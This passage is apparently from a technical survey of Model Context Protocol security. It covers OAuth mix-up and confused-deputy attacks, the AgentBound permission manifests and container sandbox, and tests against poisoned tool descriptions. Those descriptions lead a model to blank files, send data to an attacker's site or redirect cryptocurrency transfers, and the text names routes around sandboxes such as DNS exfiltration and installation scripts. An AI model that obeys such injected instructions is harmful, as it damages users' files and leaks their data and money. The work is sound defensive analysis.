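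Audience binding has two limits. Clients must always send the `resource` field, but it binds the token only if the authorization server supports the field. An access token is also normally a bearer token, usable by whoever holds it, so a thief can still present it at the server it was meant for. The maintainers recommend short token lifetimes to limit the damage.

### Attacks on the login

A client deals with many authorization servers, and an attacker may run one of them. In a mix-up attack, the client starts a login at the attacker's authorization server, perhaps because a malicious tool server named it. The attacker's server redirects the browser to a legitimate one, such as the login page of the user's file store. The user approves, and the legitimate server returns a code to the client. The client has recorded the attacker's server as the one it is using, so it sends the code there to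 exchange it for a token. PKCE does not prevent the theft, because the client sends the secret along with the code. Resource indicators don't prevent it either, because the attacker's server handles the request before the legitimate server does.

Issuer validation addresses this attack. Before opening the browser, the client records the identifier of the chosen authorization server. An honest authorization server should include its own identifier, `iss`, in the response that carries the code. If the two identifiers differ, the client must discard the response and must not send the code to any server. If `iss` is missing, the client rejects the response only if the server's metadata indicates support for it.

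The recorded identifier must be genuine. Otherwise, an attacker could publish metadata that names the honest server as issuer, and the comparison would succeed. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) therefore requires the client to reject a metadata document whose issuer differs from the one it used to build the document's address. A gap remains when an honest server does not send `iss`. Sending it is still only recommended, though the maintainers expect to make it mandatory in a later revision.

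Another attack exploits consent that the user gave earlier. In MCP's guidance, "confused deputy" has a narrower meaning and refers to this attack. It targets proxy servers that connect many MCP clients to one outside service under a single client ID. After a user approves the proxy once, the outside service may store a cookie in the browser and skip the consent page next time. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, gives their own address for receiving authorization codes, and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent page, and the proxy sends a new code to the attacker. The attacker can exchange the code for an access token and use the proxy as if they were the user. To prevent this, the proxy must ask for consent separately for each client before it sends the user to the outside service, and its consent page must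 show the client's name, the scopes and the address that will receive the code.

The discovery step also adds some risk. A malicious tool server can supply a metadata address that points into the client's internal network or at a cloud metadata service, and a client that doesn't check the address will fetch it. The guidance is for clients to require HTTPS and block private address ranges.

### The revisions from 2024 to 2026

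MCP had no authorization rules when it appeared, and the present design took four revisions.

| Revision | Authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None in the protocol |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 for servers reached over HTTP; clients look for the login service at the tool server's own domain |
| June 2025 | Separate roles for tool server and authorization server; metadata document and resource indicators become mandatory |
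| November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents; consent in stages as the agent needs more scopes |
| July 2026 | Issuer validation; stored client credentials tied to the server that issued them; Dynamic Client Registration deprecated |

The June 2025 revision changed the most. Under the March design, the developer of a tool server often also had to build or front a login service, while the June design lets the server point to an existing one. *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity*, from the identity vendor Descope, describes the June change as an overhaul. *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026), from another vendor, Auth0, covers the staged consent added in November 2025.

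The July 2026 changes mostly close gaps between parties that already follow the rules. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) classifies the authorization items as minor. One of them requires that when a tool server switches to a different authorization server, the client register again and not reuse its old credentials there. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* counts six authorization proposals in the release, including the rule for accumulating scopes and a documented way to renew tokens.

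### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

Under the standard flow, each employee in a company must authorize each server separately. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, reports that repeated consent prompts are among the biggest complaints from enterprise users. The extension of the same name, stable since June 2026, moves the decision to an administrator. It grew out of Parecki's (2025) proposal, *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows*.

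In the flow that the Model Context Protocol extension defines, the employee signs in once through the company's identity provider, the service that handles employee logins. For each permitted tool server, the client presents a signed statement from the identity provider to that server's authorization server, which validates the statement and returns an access token without a browser redirect or consent page. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* explains that employees inherit access from the groups and roles they already have. Anthropic built the first implementation. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, has added support to its Rovo MCP server in a private beta and still issues its own scoped tokens after checking the statement.

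The extension gives a security team a single place to see and withdraw access. When an employee leaves a group, they can lose access to the matching servers without anyone having to find individual grants. The extension changes who approves a connection, but leaves the contents of each call to other checks. It also removes the employee's chance to notice an odd request and refuse it, so if a group's access is too broad, every member's agent gets that access.

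### What a valid token leaves open

Authorization was optional in the June 2025 text of MCP, Model Context Protocol (2025), and it still is. An operator can comply fully with the specification while running a remote server that anyone may call.

This makes compliance hard to measure. A server without OAuth, like most of those Padilla tested, does not violate the specification. Kraishan's estimate that 0.54% of servers forward the caller's token comes closer to a rate of violations, since the specification forbids the practice, but many of the scanned servers run locally and receive no such tokens. The project's own conformance tests cover software kits. Its Model Context Protocol blog reports that the official Ruby kit passes all of them, but a developer can build on a conformant kit and leave authorization switched off.

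The OAuth flow does not apply to local servers. The maintainers recommend that a server that communicates over standard input and output take its credentials from the environment, typically an API key that the user pasted into a configuration file. The key has whatever rights its issuer gave it, and the server never sends a scope challenge. OAuth would not confine the process anyway, because the operating system does not check scopes when the process opens a file.

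Scopes are also coarse. `files:read` usually covers all the files in an account, while a task may need only one folder for ten minutes. A server may work out the required scopes from a call's arguments, so an operator could define one scope per folder, but each extra scope adds a permission request for users who are already tired of them. Operators more often need their own checks in addition to the scope check. The maintainers list relying on a token's scopes alone as a mistake. A token with `files:read` should still not give access to another customer's files.

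The most fundamental limit is that a token records only what the user once allowed, not what the user wants now. In the GitHub case that the NSA described, the agent never exceeded the rights it had been granted. SlashID's *Breaking MCP at the Identity Layer* describes four gaps "where every token is valid and nothing in the OAuth stack fires." These gaps remain under the July 2026 rules, even with Enterprise-Managed Authorization.

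### Roots and tool annotations

Two other MCP features resemble access control but are only advisory. The first is roots, which are directories that a client names to a server as relevant to the work, such as a project folder. Model Context Protocol's page on roots calls them "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism", and the protocol does not confine a server to them, though a user who picks a folder in a dialog could easily take it for a boundary. A well-written server checks each path against the roots, but a malicious or buggy one can ignore them.

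The Model Context Protocol's maintainers deprecated roots in July 2026, partly because few clients had implemented them, according to the proposal to remove them. They suggest passing directories as tool arguments or in the server's configuration instead. This is simpler, but the server still has to keep to the directory it receives.

Tool annotations include four yes-or-no hints, with deliberately cautious defaults:

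| Hint | Question | Default | Possible use by a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something? | Yes | Warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Is a repeated call harmless? | No | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it reach outside systems? | Yes | Treat the output as suspect |

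*Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recounts the dispute behind the protocol's tool annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of the protocol, asked during review how a client could use an annotation it cannot trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. The compromise was to label every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

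Hints are still somewhat useful when a server is already trusted. A company that runs its own servers can let tools marked read-only run without approval and require approval for those marked destructive. As of March 2026, however, most clients treated a server as trusted once it was installed, and none let users filter tools by annotation. The nearest equivalent was a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of its users had turned on.

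Even truthful annotations describe only one tool at a time, but the danger often comes from combining tools. A tool that searches email is fairly harmless alone. If the same session also has tools that read web pages and send messages, an attacker could plant instructions on a web page that lead the agent to send out the user's private mail. Five open proposals would add annotations for such risks, and two of them cover trust, sensitivity and governance in some detail. The maintainers recommend network controls and sandboxes to guarantee that a tool cannot send data out.

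## Permission manifests for tool servers

A permission manifest lists the files, network addresses and secrets that a tool server needs, whereas a tool annotation describes what a tool does to its surroundings. The manifest uses a fixed vocabulary so that a program can hold the server to the list. Android works similarly. An app's developer lists the permissions the app needs, and the operating system withholds the rest. Bühler and colleagues adapted the idea to MCP servers in AgentBound, which consists of a manifest format, a program that drafts manifests from source code, and a container that enforces them.

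### How AgentBound got its vocabulary

Under deny by default, a server can get only the kinds of access listed in the vocabulary, so the vocabulary has to cover everything servers legitimately do. Bühler and colleagues began by searching Google Scholar and DBLP, a computer science bibliography, for work on applications of AI agents. They found 23 items, discarded 12 that dealt with non-technical matters such as the effects on society, and extracted 16 use cases from the other 11.

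They then broke each use case into technical actions and matched each action to the closest Android permission. Retrieving web pages, for instance, corresponds to Android's `INTERNET` permission. Medical uses also need storage, the camera, the microphone and body sensors.

MCP servers run mostly on desktop computers, so the researchers compared the result with the permission model of macOS. They pruned permissions tied to phone hardware, such as body sensors, and merged close variants, such as precise and approximate location. Finally they added environment variables, process management and the clipboard. None of the use cases called for these, but a desktop server may need them once everything else is blocked. The result has 18 entries in five categories:

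| Category | Declared capabilities (the prefix `mcp.ac.` omitted) |
|---|---|
| Filesystem | `filesystem.read`, `filesystem.write`, `filesystem.delete` |
| System | `system.env.read`, `system.env.write`, `system.exec`, `system.process` |
| Network | `network.client`, `network.server`, `network.bluetooth` |
| Peripherals | `peripheral.camera`, `peripheral.microphone`, `peripheral.speaker`, `peripheral.screen.capture` |
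| Others | `location`, `notifications.post`, `clipboard.read`, `clipboard.write` |

The evaluation counts only 17 capabilities per server, possibly because Bühler and colleagues let an enforcement engine treat writing and deleting files as one capability.

Li and colleagues arrived at a similar list by sorting the resources that existing servers' code used. Their list also includes memory, such as memory shared between programs. AgentBound has no entry for memory, but hardly any of the servers that Li and colleagues surveyed used it directly.

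The vocabulary covers a computer's resources but not actions in an online service. For example, Android's permission to read the calendar appears in the personal assistant use case but has no counterpart in the final list. A server that reads a user's mail and one that sends mail would both declare `network.client`. Separating those two rights requires OAuth scopes or a check on the tool call.

### From declared capabilities to runtime permissions

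The documentation agent from the first section uses a FileSystem server, whose manifest has this form (with the description reworded):

```json
{
  "description": "Gives the model access to files on this computer.",
  "capabilities": [
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.read",
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.write"
  ]
}
```

The Fetch server's manifest has one entry, `mcp.ac.network.client`. Neither manifest names a directory or a website, because a server's developer can't know where each user keeps their source code or which libraries that code uses.

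When the agent first runs, AgentBound asks the user to supply those details by turning each declared capability into runtime permissions. Here the user approves read access to the source directory and write access to the README, and specifies the web addresses that the Fetch server may contact. Permissions that change between runs, such as access to a different directory each time, need new consent at every run.

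Let *D* be the set of declared capabilities and *G* the set of runtime permissions requested for this run and approved by the user. Each permission *g* in *G* has a kind *k*(*g*), such as `filesystem.read`. The server may run only if

*k*(*g*) ∈ *D* for every *g* ∈ *G*,

and the permitted set *P* is then equal to *G*. If the agent asks for a runtime permission outside the manifest, such as access to environment variables for the FileSystem server, AgentBound aborts the run.

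Most of the protection comes from the runtime permissions, *G*. In an example from Bühler and colleagues, a poisoned tool description leads the model to blank every file it reads and send the contents to the attacker's website through `web-fetch`. The declared capabilities allow both actions, since one server may write files and the other may use the network. The runtime permissions block both, because the source directory is read-only and the attacker's site is not on the list of approved addresses. The attack could still blank the README, because the agent needs to write there. If the user had approved writing to the whole home directory, the manifest would not have protected the source files either.

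The manifest adds an upper limit on a server's access that doesn't depend on how carefully the user reviews requests. A weather server that declares only network access can't open any files, even if the user would have approved the request.

Server developers can also put fixed runtime permissions in the manifest, such as the address of the one web service that a server uses. Agent developers can import these permissions so that the user doesn't have to be asked about them. Someone who writes a malicious server also writes its manifest and can add an address of their own, but that address has to appear in plain text, unlike the one hidden in the code of the malicious maps server.

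### Drafting manifests automatically

Thousands of MCP servers already exist without manifests. AgentBound's generator drafts one from a server's code and documentation:

1. An agent built on gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, explores the repository. It writes a short description of the server and a list of capabilities, with a reason for each. It does this five times, because the model's answers vary between runs.
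2. Ordinary code checks the output. It rejects duplicate entries, entries outside the vocabulary and entries without a reason.
3. A second agent, built on the larger gpt-5, reads the five drafts alongside the code and writes the final manifest.

The generator lists directories one level at a time and skips the files of dependencies (the outside libraries that a server uses), because a large repository would overflow the model's context. This makes some accesses harder to find. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Anthropic's Git MCP server, where the tool `git_add` passes a list of file names to a library, which opens the files. A generator that does not read the library has to infer the file access from the call.

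Bühler and colleagues also noticed that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to make things up instead of opening the files. Non-reasoning models read the code more reliably. The researchers observed this in models from 2025, but they still enabled reasoning for gpt-5 in the last step.

They took the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars on PulseMCP and could download 296 of them. They ran the generator on each server twice, first with their own vocabulary and then with Android's complete list of permissions. The two runs cost $99.25 in model fees, or about 17 cents per final manifest.

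| Resource | Share of servers, AgentBound's vocabulary | Share of servers, Android's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 83.1% | 90.5% |
| Environment variables (reading) | 79.6% | no equivalent |
| Files (reading) | 74.1% | 50.3% |
| Files (writing) | 49.3% | 40.8% |

The Android run checked whether servers need any permissions that are in Android's list but not in AgentBound's. It produced a few phone permissions, such as reading text messages, each for fewer than 2% of servers. These servers turned out to use a command-line program to control a phone connected to the computer, and AgentBound covers running such a program with `system.exec`. Bühler and colleagues conclude that their vocabulary is complete for real servers. But the generator rejects any entry outside the vocabulary it is using, so neither run could have revealed a need missing from both lists.

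The two runs also differ on network permissions for about 22 servers. Android's permission covers programs that only listen for connections, while `network.client` covers outgoing connections, which may explain part of the difference. The rest is probably noise in the generator.

Estimates from other studies differ more. Li and colleagues searched server code and found file access in 24% of servers. Huang and colleagues used a model to classify 4,806 servers from summaries of their tools, and 44.3% showed some sign of file access. AgentBound's figure of 74.1% is for popular servers and includes incidental reads, such as loading a configuration file. The difference in estimates for starting other programs is harder to explain. Li and colleagues found system calls in 48% of servers, whereas AgentBound's generator declared process control or command execution for only a small minority. The categories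 don't match exactly, but the discrepancy is worth checking because a server that can run any command can do almost anything its sandbox allows.

### Testing the 80.9%

The summary of the AgentBound paper gives an accuracy of 80.9% for generated manifests. The figure comes from developers. Bühler and colleagues posted a manifest on the GitHub page of each of the 96 most popular servers and asked the maintainers whether its entries were correct and whether anything was missing. About 74% of the maintainers never replied. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

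| Outcome | Manifests |
|---|---|
| Accepted as correct and complete | 17 |
| Rejected as inaccurate | 4 |
| Still under discussion | 4 |
| No answer | 71 |

The accuracy is 17 / (17 + 4), or about 81%, and covers only the 21 of 96 manifests that received a verdict. That is a small sample, so the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for proportions from small samples, is wide, from about 60% to 92%. If the four open discussions all ended in rejection, the accuracy would fall to 68%.

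The interval doesn't account for the maintainers who didn't reply, and they may differ from those who did. It is also unclear how carefully those who replied checked. One acceptance reads "It's accurate, thanks", which is a reasonable reply to an unrequested automated note but is little evidence that the maintainer compared every entry with the code.

Bühler and colleagues also report a recall (the share of needed capabilities that the manifest includes) of 100%. They infer this because no developer pointed out a missing capability. That is weak evidence, because a missing entry is harder to notice than a surplus one.

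For a second, more demanding check, two of the researchers divided the 48 most popular servers between them, read the code and documentation, and wrote a manifest for each server by hand. Each manifest covered 17 possible capabilities, which gave 816 yes-or-no entries to compare. The generated manifests matched the handwritten ones on 787 of these entries, or 96.4%.

This sounds better than it is, because most servers need only a few capabilities and most of the 816 answers are an easy "no". Imagine a generator that ignores the code and gives every server the same three capabilities: outgoing network connections, reading environment variables and reading files. Judged against the manifests that AgentBound generated for the 296 servers, its agreement would be at most

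1 − (0.169 + 0.204 + 0.259 + 0.493) / 17 ≈ 93%.

The first three numbers in the bracket are each the share of servers that don't need one of the three capabilities, and the last is the share that also write files. Rarer capabilities would lower the result a little. AgentBound's generator does better than this, but by much less than one might expect from the 96.4% figure.

The generated manifest was identical to the handwritten one for 28 of the 48 servers (58%). It differed in one capability for 14 servers, in two for four servers, and in three for one server. The worst generated manifest, for a server called Clerk, lacked four capabilities.

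Of the 29 wrong entries, 23 were capabilities that the generator had missed and 6 were surplus. These counts are hard to reconcile with the 100% recall from the developer survey, and they conflict with the precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.96 that the paper gives for the manual check. Precision is the share of listed capabilities that the server needs, so recall must be lower than precision when misses outnumber extras across all entries. If the 48 servers resemble the full set of 296, the generator listed at least 137 capabilities for them, of which about 131 were right. Recall would then be around 131 / (131 + 23), or 85%, with roughly one in seven needed capabilities missing.

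The manual check is the better guide to omissions because the two readers listed what each server needs without starting from a generated draft. However, only one of them read each server, so the check doesn't measure how often two careful readers would disagree. Both had also helped to develop the system they were judging.

Each researcher spent eight hours writing the manifests for 24 servers, or 20 minutes per server. A generated draft costs 17 cents, but someone still has to review it, and the study did not time the reviews. Striking out a surplus entry may take a minute, but finding a missing one requires reading the code, which is most of the work of writing the manifest by hand.

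### Missing and surplus entries

Suppose the generated manifest for a database server lacks `system.env.read`. The server tries to read the database password from an environment variable, finds nothing and fails. The user can't fix this by approving the access, because AgentBound refuses any runtime permission the manifest doesn't cover. Someone has to correct the manifest first. If the missing capability belongs to a rarely used function, the failure may come weeks later and look like an ordinary bug.

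A server still works when its manifest lists a permission it doesn't need. One maintainer surveyed pointed out that `filesystem.read` was unnecessary for a server that only contacted web services. Such an entry gives no access by itself, but it lets AgentBound ask the user for access to a directory, and a user tired of such requests may well approve. Anyone who later takes over the server can then read that directory.

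Users therefore have a reason to report missing entries, while surplus ones can stay for years, so a developer who wants fewer complaints will tend to declare too much. As a partial remedy, some of the maintainers proposed marking each capability as required or optional, so that a strict sandbox can start with only the required ones. Another maintainer objected that `system.env.read` should apply only to the variables the server uses. AgentBound already handles this at the next stage, when it prompts the user for specific variables. The objection matters because about four in five servers read environment variables, and many of them get their API keys that way.

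The generator itself errs by omitting capabilities. For the manifests that developers accepted, the five drafts often contained extra capabilities, such as running commands or capturing the screen, which the final step removed. The 23 omissions suggest that this step may sometimes remove too much, although the drafts may have lacked those capabilities from the start.

A more basic limit is that a manifest generated from source code describes what the code does, which can be more than the task requires. AgentBound prompts its generator to list only the minimum permissions. But if a developer has added a function that uploads usage statistics, the code needs network access, and only a person can decide whether the user needs that function.

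### Other formats for declaring permissions

ToolHive, a program from the company Stacklok that runs MCP servers in isolation, uses permission profiles that name concrete resources from the start. A profile in the format that Stacklok's *Filesystem access* documents could look like this, with invented paths and an invented host:

```json
{
  "read": ["/home/ana/notes"],
  "write": ["/home/ana/reports"],
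  "network": {
    "outbound": {
      "allow_host": ["weather.example.org"],
      "allow_port": [443]
    }
  }
}
```

This corresponds to AgentBound's runtime permissions without the layer of declared capabilities above them. The user can apply the profile directly, but the format does not distinguish the permissions a server's developer requested from those the user chose to allow.

ToolHive's registry supplies default profiles for many servers. The GitHub server's default allows connections to GitHub's services, according to Stacklok's *Network isolation*. Stacklok's *Custom permissions* shows an entry with read access to `/data`, write access to `/tmp` and connections to any subdomain of `google.com`. It advises users to review such defaults before relying on them. The advice is sound, because a rule that allows all of Google's subdomains also allows services such as Google Forms, where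 an attacker can collect data. A company can write a tighter profile, like the one in Stacklok's *Who are your MCP servers talking to?*, which limits the Fetch server to the local machine, the company's own domain and its Atlassian account. That profile would also prevent the server from fetching public documentation.

Huang and colleagues propose a separate, more precise declaration for each tool. They suggest adding an `fs_scope` field to the `tools/list` reply to list the paths that a tool may read and those it may also write. A client could show these permissions to the user before approval and then enforce them.

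They base their argument on tools that can access more than their descriptions imply. In the Git server, `git_add` prepares files for a commit. It should accept only files inside the chosen repository, but it did not check where they were. A path containing `../`, which means the directory above, could add a private key from elsewhere on the disk, and a second tool that displays pending changes would then return the key's contents to the agent. Release 2026.1.14 fixed the flaw. The maintainers also removed `git_init`, which could turn any writable directory into a repository, including the one that holds the user's SSH keys.

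Huang and colleagues work out a tool's proper scope from the server's launch settings, the tool's path parameters, its description and the paths visible in the source code. A language model drafts a policy, and their software adds access to the files that the program needs to run. The policy for `git_add` allows reading and writing in the workspace but only reading in the dependencies. The researchers then run a harmless call inside a sandbox to check that the tool still works.

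They confirmed 150 cases in which an attack succeeded without the sandbox and failed with it, while the harmless call still went through. Because a case counted only if it passed all three tests, this total doesn't show how often the inferred policies are right. One successful call also can't show whether a policy allows an unnecessary path or omits one that another call would need. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the accuracy of the inferred boundaries. AgentBound's manifests are coarser, but they have been compared with handwritten ones.

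Enforcing permissions for each tool is also technically difficult because the operating system can't link an access to the tool call that caused it. If several tools share one server process, a client would have to start a separate process for each tool or change the sandbox's limits between calls.

A manifest also has to be genuine and up to date. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) contains a sample manifest for a filesystem server that adds a version number, an expiry time and the publisher's cryptographic signature to the list of operations and permissions. The signature lets a client detect changes made by anyone other than the publisher, but it doesn't protect against a publisher who turns malicious. The paper presents the sample explicitly as an illustration and doesn't implement or test it. IETF's *draft-serra-mcp-discovery-uri-04*, a proposal for helping clients find MCP servers, also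 defines a server manifest with a signature and an expiry date, along with fields for authentication and a "trust class". These fields mainly help a client decide whether to connect to a server and how to log in.

Each server's entry in the official MCP registry is a file named `server.json`. Glama's *Official MCP Registry server.json requirements* (2026) describes a section of this file for metadata that the publisher supplies. A publisher could put a permission list there, but it would have no effect until clients agreed on its format and enforced it.

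Sometimes an installer mentions permissions that nothing enforces. Anthropic's Claude Desktop can install a local server from a bundle, a single file with the program and a manifest. Anthropic's *Desktop Extensions* says the installation window shows "Required permissions and configuration", and the Model Context Protocol bundle documentation describes users granting permissions there. Yet *Build MCPB*, a guide for bundle developers, warns that the manifest "has no permissions block" and that the server runs with all the user's privileges. If a user picks a folder in the settings, the host passes the choice to the server as an argument or an environment variable, and the server's own code has to respect it.

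*agent-bound* (dortort, 2026), an experimental reimplementation of AgentBound, has the same gap between declaring permissions and enforcing them. It reduces the vocabulary to seven capabilities and replaces the language models with a pattern search of the code. It can report whether an access should be allowed but doesn't intercept it, and its documentation recommends pairing it with a real sandbox. One of its sample manifests, for a server that controls a web browser, declares five of the seven capabilities, including running commands. For a server with needs this broad, a list of capabilities rules out very little, and the protection depends on how narrowly the sandbox can limit each one.

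## Sandboxes that confine the server

When a sandboxed server tries to open a file or a network connection, the operating system or a runtime beneath the server checks the attempt against the permissions that the user approved. Injected text can change which tool the model calls and with what arguments, but it can't change these permissions, because the code that enforces them never reads the model's text.

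In AgentBound, the sandbox is a container, a group of processes that the Linux kernel gives its own view of files, network and other processes. Bühler and colleagues sandbox each server rather than the agent because many different agents use the same servers. A manifest that comes with a server can then work wherever the server runs, and the server's code needs no changes.

### How AgentBound starts a server

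Once the user has approved the runtime permissions, the server starts in these steps:

1. The engine creates a container with Docker, the most common software for the purpose. At this point, the container has none of the user's files.
2. The engine mounts the approved directories in the container, each as read-only or as writable, and passes in only the environment variables on the list.
3. A script inside the container downloads and installs the server's package from npm or from PyPI, the main index of Python packages. The network is still open.
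4. The script looks up the IP addresses of the allowed hostnames and adds a firewall rule for each address, using the Linux tool `iptables`.
5. The firewall blocks all other traffic, and the server begins to answer the client.

For the documentation agent, someone could get roughly the same result by hand with commands like these, which use invented paths and a reserved example address and assume that the FileSystem server is already in an image (a packaged copy of a program and its files):

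```text
# FileSystem server: no network, two mounts
docker run -i --rm --network none \
  --mount type=bind,src=/home/ana/app/src,dst=/src,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src=/home/ana/app/README.md,dst=/README.md \
  filesystem-server

# Firewall inside the Fetch server's container
iptables -A OUTPUT -d 203.0.113.10 -j ACCEPT
iptables -A OUTPUT -j DROP
```

The client exchanges messages with the server over the container's standard input and output, so a server without network access can still answer tool calls.

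Bühler and colleagues chose address rules partly because they considered Docker's own network drivers too easy to misconfigure. Kubernetes, a system for managing many containers, can filter by domain name, but they judged it too heavy for one user's machine.

### The poisoned description inside the sandbox

The poisoned description from the previous section contains instructions for the model to blank each file it reads and to report the contents to `malicious.org`. Inside AgentBound, the attack would proceed like this:

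| Step | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the poisoned description | Succeeds | The description is text sent over the protocol, which the sandbox does not inspect |
| `read-file` on `src/parser.py` | Succeeds | The source directory is mounted |
| `write-file` with empty content on the same file | Fails | The mount is read-only |
| `web-fetch` to `malicious.org` with the contents in the address | Fails | The firewall has no rule for that site |

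The agent is still under the attacker's influence after the last step. The source code is in the model's context, and the model may respond to the errors by trying something else. It could put the code into a request to the documentation site, which the firewall allows, though the attacker would then need some way to read that site's logs. An attacker could also get data out by encoding it in name lookups, if the container can still send them to outside servers. Bühler and colleagues don't report a test of this.

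### The attack tests

The first test used a server that Bühler and colleagues wrote to steal a private SSH key. Without a sandbox, the server read the key and sent it out. With only the network blocked, it read the key but could not send it. In the full sandbox, it could not open the key file.

The difference between the last two settings matters more when an agent has several servers. A server without network access can still return the key as a tool result, which puts it in the model's context. A poisoned description could then get the model to pass the key to a second server that has network access. Preventing the first server from reading the key prevents this leak.

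The other tests used 14 public cases. Four came from the attack set that Song and colleagues published, and ten from a collection of deliberately vulnerable servers for security practice. The sandbox blocked eight and failed to block five. The remaining case combines several attacks, and the outcome depends on which one the attacker uses.

| Attack type | Blocked | Not blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Application-level attack | 4 | 2 |
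| Tool poisoning | 2 | 0 |
| Rug pull | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 2 |
| Puppet attack | 0 | 1 |
| Combination of types | depends on the attack path | depends on the attack path |

Bühler and colleagues give a total of nine prevented attacks, which appears to include the combined case.

The firewall allowed connections only to Google's maps service, so it blocked the malicious maps server's requests to its hidden address. A weather server that changed its destination in a similar way failed for the same reason. In two of the practice servers, limits on file access and shell commands stopped the attack.

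The puppet attack got through the sandbox. The description of a server that tells the time included an instruction to redirect all cryptocurrency transfers to a "privacy proxy", identified by a wallet address. When the user asks for a transfer, the model calls a legitimate wallet tool with the wrong recipient. Rules about files and hosts don't block this, because the time server doesn't open a file or a connection, and the wallet server contacts its usual service whoever the recipient is.

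A server for the messaging service WeChat was vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. The server needs its database, so the policy has to allow the connection that carries the malicious command. Both this and the redirected transfer are in-policy misuse. A check on the call's arguments might catch the transfer. For the SQL injection, it is better to correct the query code and restrict the server's database account.

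Two of the other three failures were prompt injections that affected only the model, and the third was a flaw in a server's code that did not involve system resources.

The 14 cases were not a random sample of real attacks, so eight out of 14 does not estimate the share of real attacks that a sandbox would stop. A set with more puppet attacks would have given a lower share. Bühler and colleagues claim that AgentBound stops every attack that targets system resources and exceeds the policy's limits. That claim is nearly a definition of enforcement, so the tests are more useful as evidence that the mechanism works than as a measure of its coverage.

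The policies were also probably tighter than many users would set. The researchers wrote the manifests for the ten practice servers by hand, and a tester from the project approved the runtime permissions. A user in a hurry might approve access to a whole home directory. The researchers do not report benign utility for the security tests, so it is unclear how often policies this tight would stop a server from doing its ordinary work.

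### The cost in time

Bühler and colleagues measured startup on a MacBook Pro and on a virtual machine running Debian, a version of Linux. They averaged five runs for each server. The sandbox added between 89 and 433 milliseconds:

| Server | Added on macOS | Added on Debian |
|---|---|---|
| SSH-key test server | 203 ms | 433 ms |
| Google Maps | 158 ms | 319 ms |
| Weather | 89 ms | 236 ms |
| Time | 160 ms | 181 ms |
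| WeChat | 321 ms | 276 ms |

The relative increase was largest for servers that do little work of their own. On Debian, the maps server took 76 ms to start without the sandbox and 395 ms with it.

A second experiment timed four common operations: reading an environment variable, reading a file, writing a file and fetching text from the web. Over 1,000 runs, the sandbox added an average of 0.6 ms per operation on macOS and 0.29 ms on Debian. At 0.6 ms each, 200 operations take an extra 0.12 seconds, far less than an agent spends waiting for the model. The paper's introduction also gives the 0.6 ms figure, which a reader could easily mistake for the sandbox's total overhead.

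Bühler and colleagues left package downloads and dependency installation out of the measurements to keep the comparison fair. In practice, these steps may take longer with AgentBound, because it installs the package inside the container, while a server that runs directly on the machine can reuse packages from an earlier run. Unless the engine keeps the container or a cache between sessions, the user waits for an installation at every start, which could easily take longer than the startup times in the table. The researchers also did not report memory use or the time users spend on consent dialogs. For an agent that starts its servers once and uses them for an hour, the measured delay is too small to justify going without a sandbox.

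### Weak points of the container

The most obvious gap is the installation step, when packages from npm and PyPI can run their own code and the firewall isn't yet in place. Docker sets up mounts and environment variables when it creates the container, so a malicious installation script could read the source directory and any API key in the container, then send them anywhere. It could not take the user's SSH key, which is not in the container. None of the reported tests covers an attack on this step. A safer design would install the package in a container without user data, save the result as an image, and start a container from that image with the network already restricted.

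A malicious server can delete the firewall rules if its process keeps the administrative right needed to change them with `iptables` from inside the container. The startup script should therefore drop this right before the server's code runs. Ideally, it would do so before the installation too, which would mean setting the rules from outside the container.

Address rules do not match websites exactly. Content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors, often serve many sites from the same address. If the documentation site uses one, the rule may also let the server reach an attacker's site on the same network. A service may also change its address after the lookup, and the server then loses a connection that the user approved. A policy that allows all of a company's subdomains is hard to express because the script can't look up addresses for names it doesn't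 know.

Devices are harder to limit. On Unix-like systems, Docker can mount a camera or microphone in the container, but the server then has full use of it, so the user can't allow one photograph and refuse a recording. Windows would need a separate implementation. Bühler and colleagues suggest a signed companion program that would decide whether to allow each use of a device, the clipboard or notifications, but they have not built it.

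The user has to trust Docker, the kernel features that separate containers, and the Python and Node.js software that runs the servers. A flaw in Docker could let a server escape to the host. Bühler and colleagues recommend adding AppArmor or SELinux, Linux systems that further restrict a process, even after it escapes the container.

### Other kinds of isolation

Containers are one of several technologies for confining a server. These technologies differ mainly in how precise their rules can be and how many existing servers will run under them.

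| Mechanism | Example | What the rules limit | Speed | Existing servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container with a firewall | AgentBound | Directories, environment variables and IP addresses, per server | 89–433 ms at startup, then under 1 ms per operation on average | Run unchanged |
| Container from a prepared image | Docker's MCP tools | Mounts, network access, processor time and memory, per server | Container startup | Run unchanged once packaged |
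| Operating-system sandbox | Anthropic's sandbox runtime | Paths and hostnames, per process | No container to start; no figures | Mostly run unchanged, but some network clients fail |
| WebAssembly | Microsoft's Wassette | Paths, hostnames and environment variables, per component | Claimed to be fast; no figures | Need rewriting |
| Micro-virtual machine | Docker Sandboxes | The workspace and network of everything inside | A second kernel has to start | Run unchanged inside the machine |

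### Operating-system sandboxes

An operating system can restrict a process without putting it in a container. Anthropic's sandbox runtime does this with Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, and with bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presents the runtime as a way to limit access to files and hosts without the overhead of starting and managing a container, and lists MCP servers among the programs it can confine.

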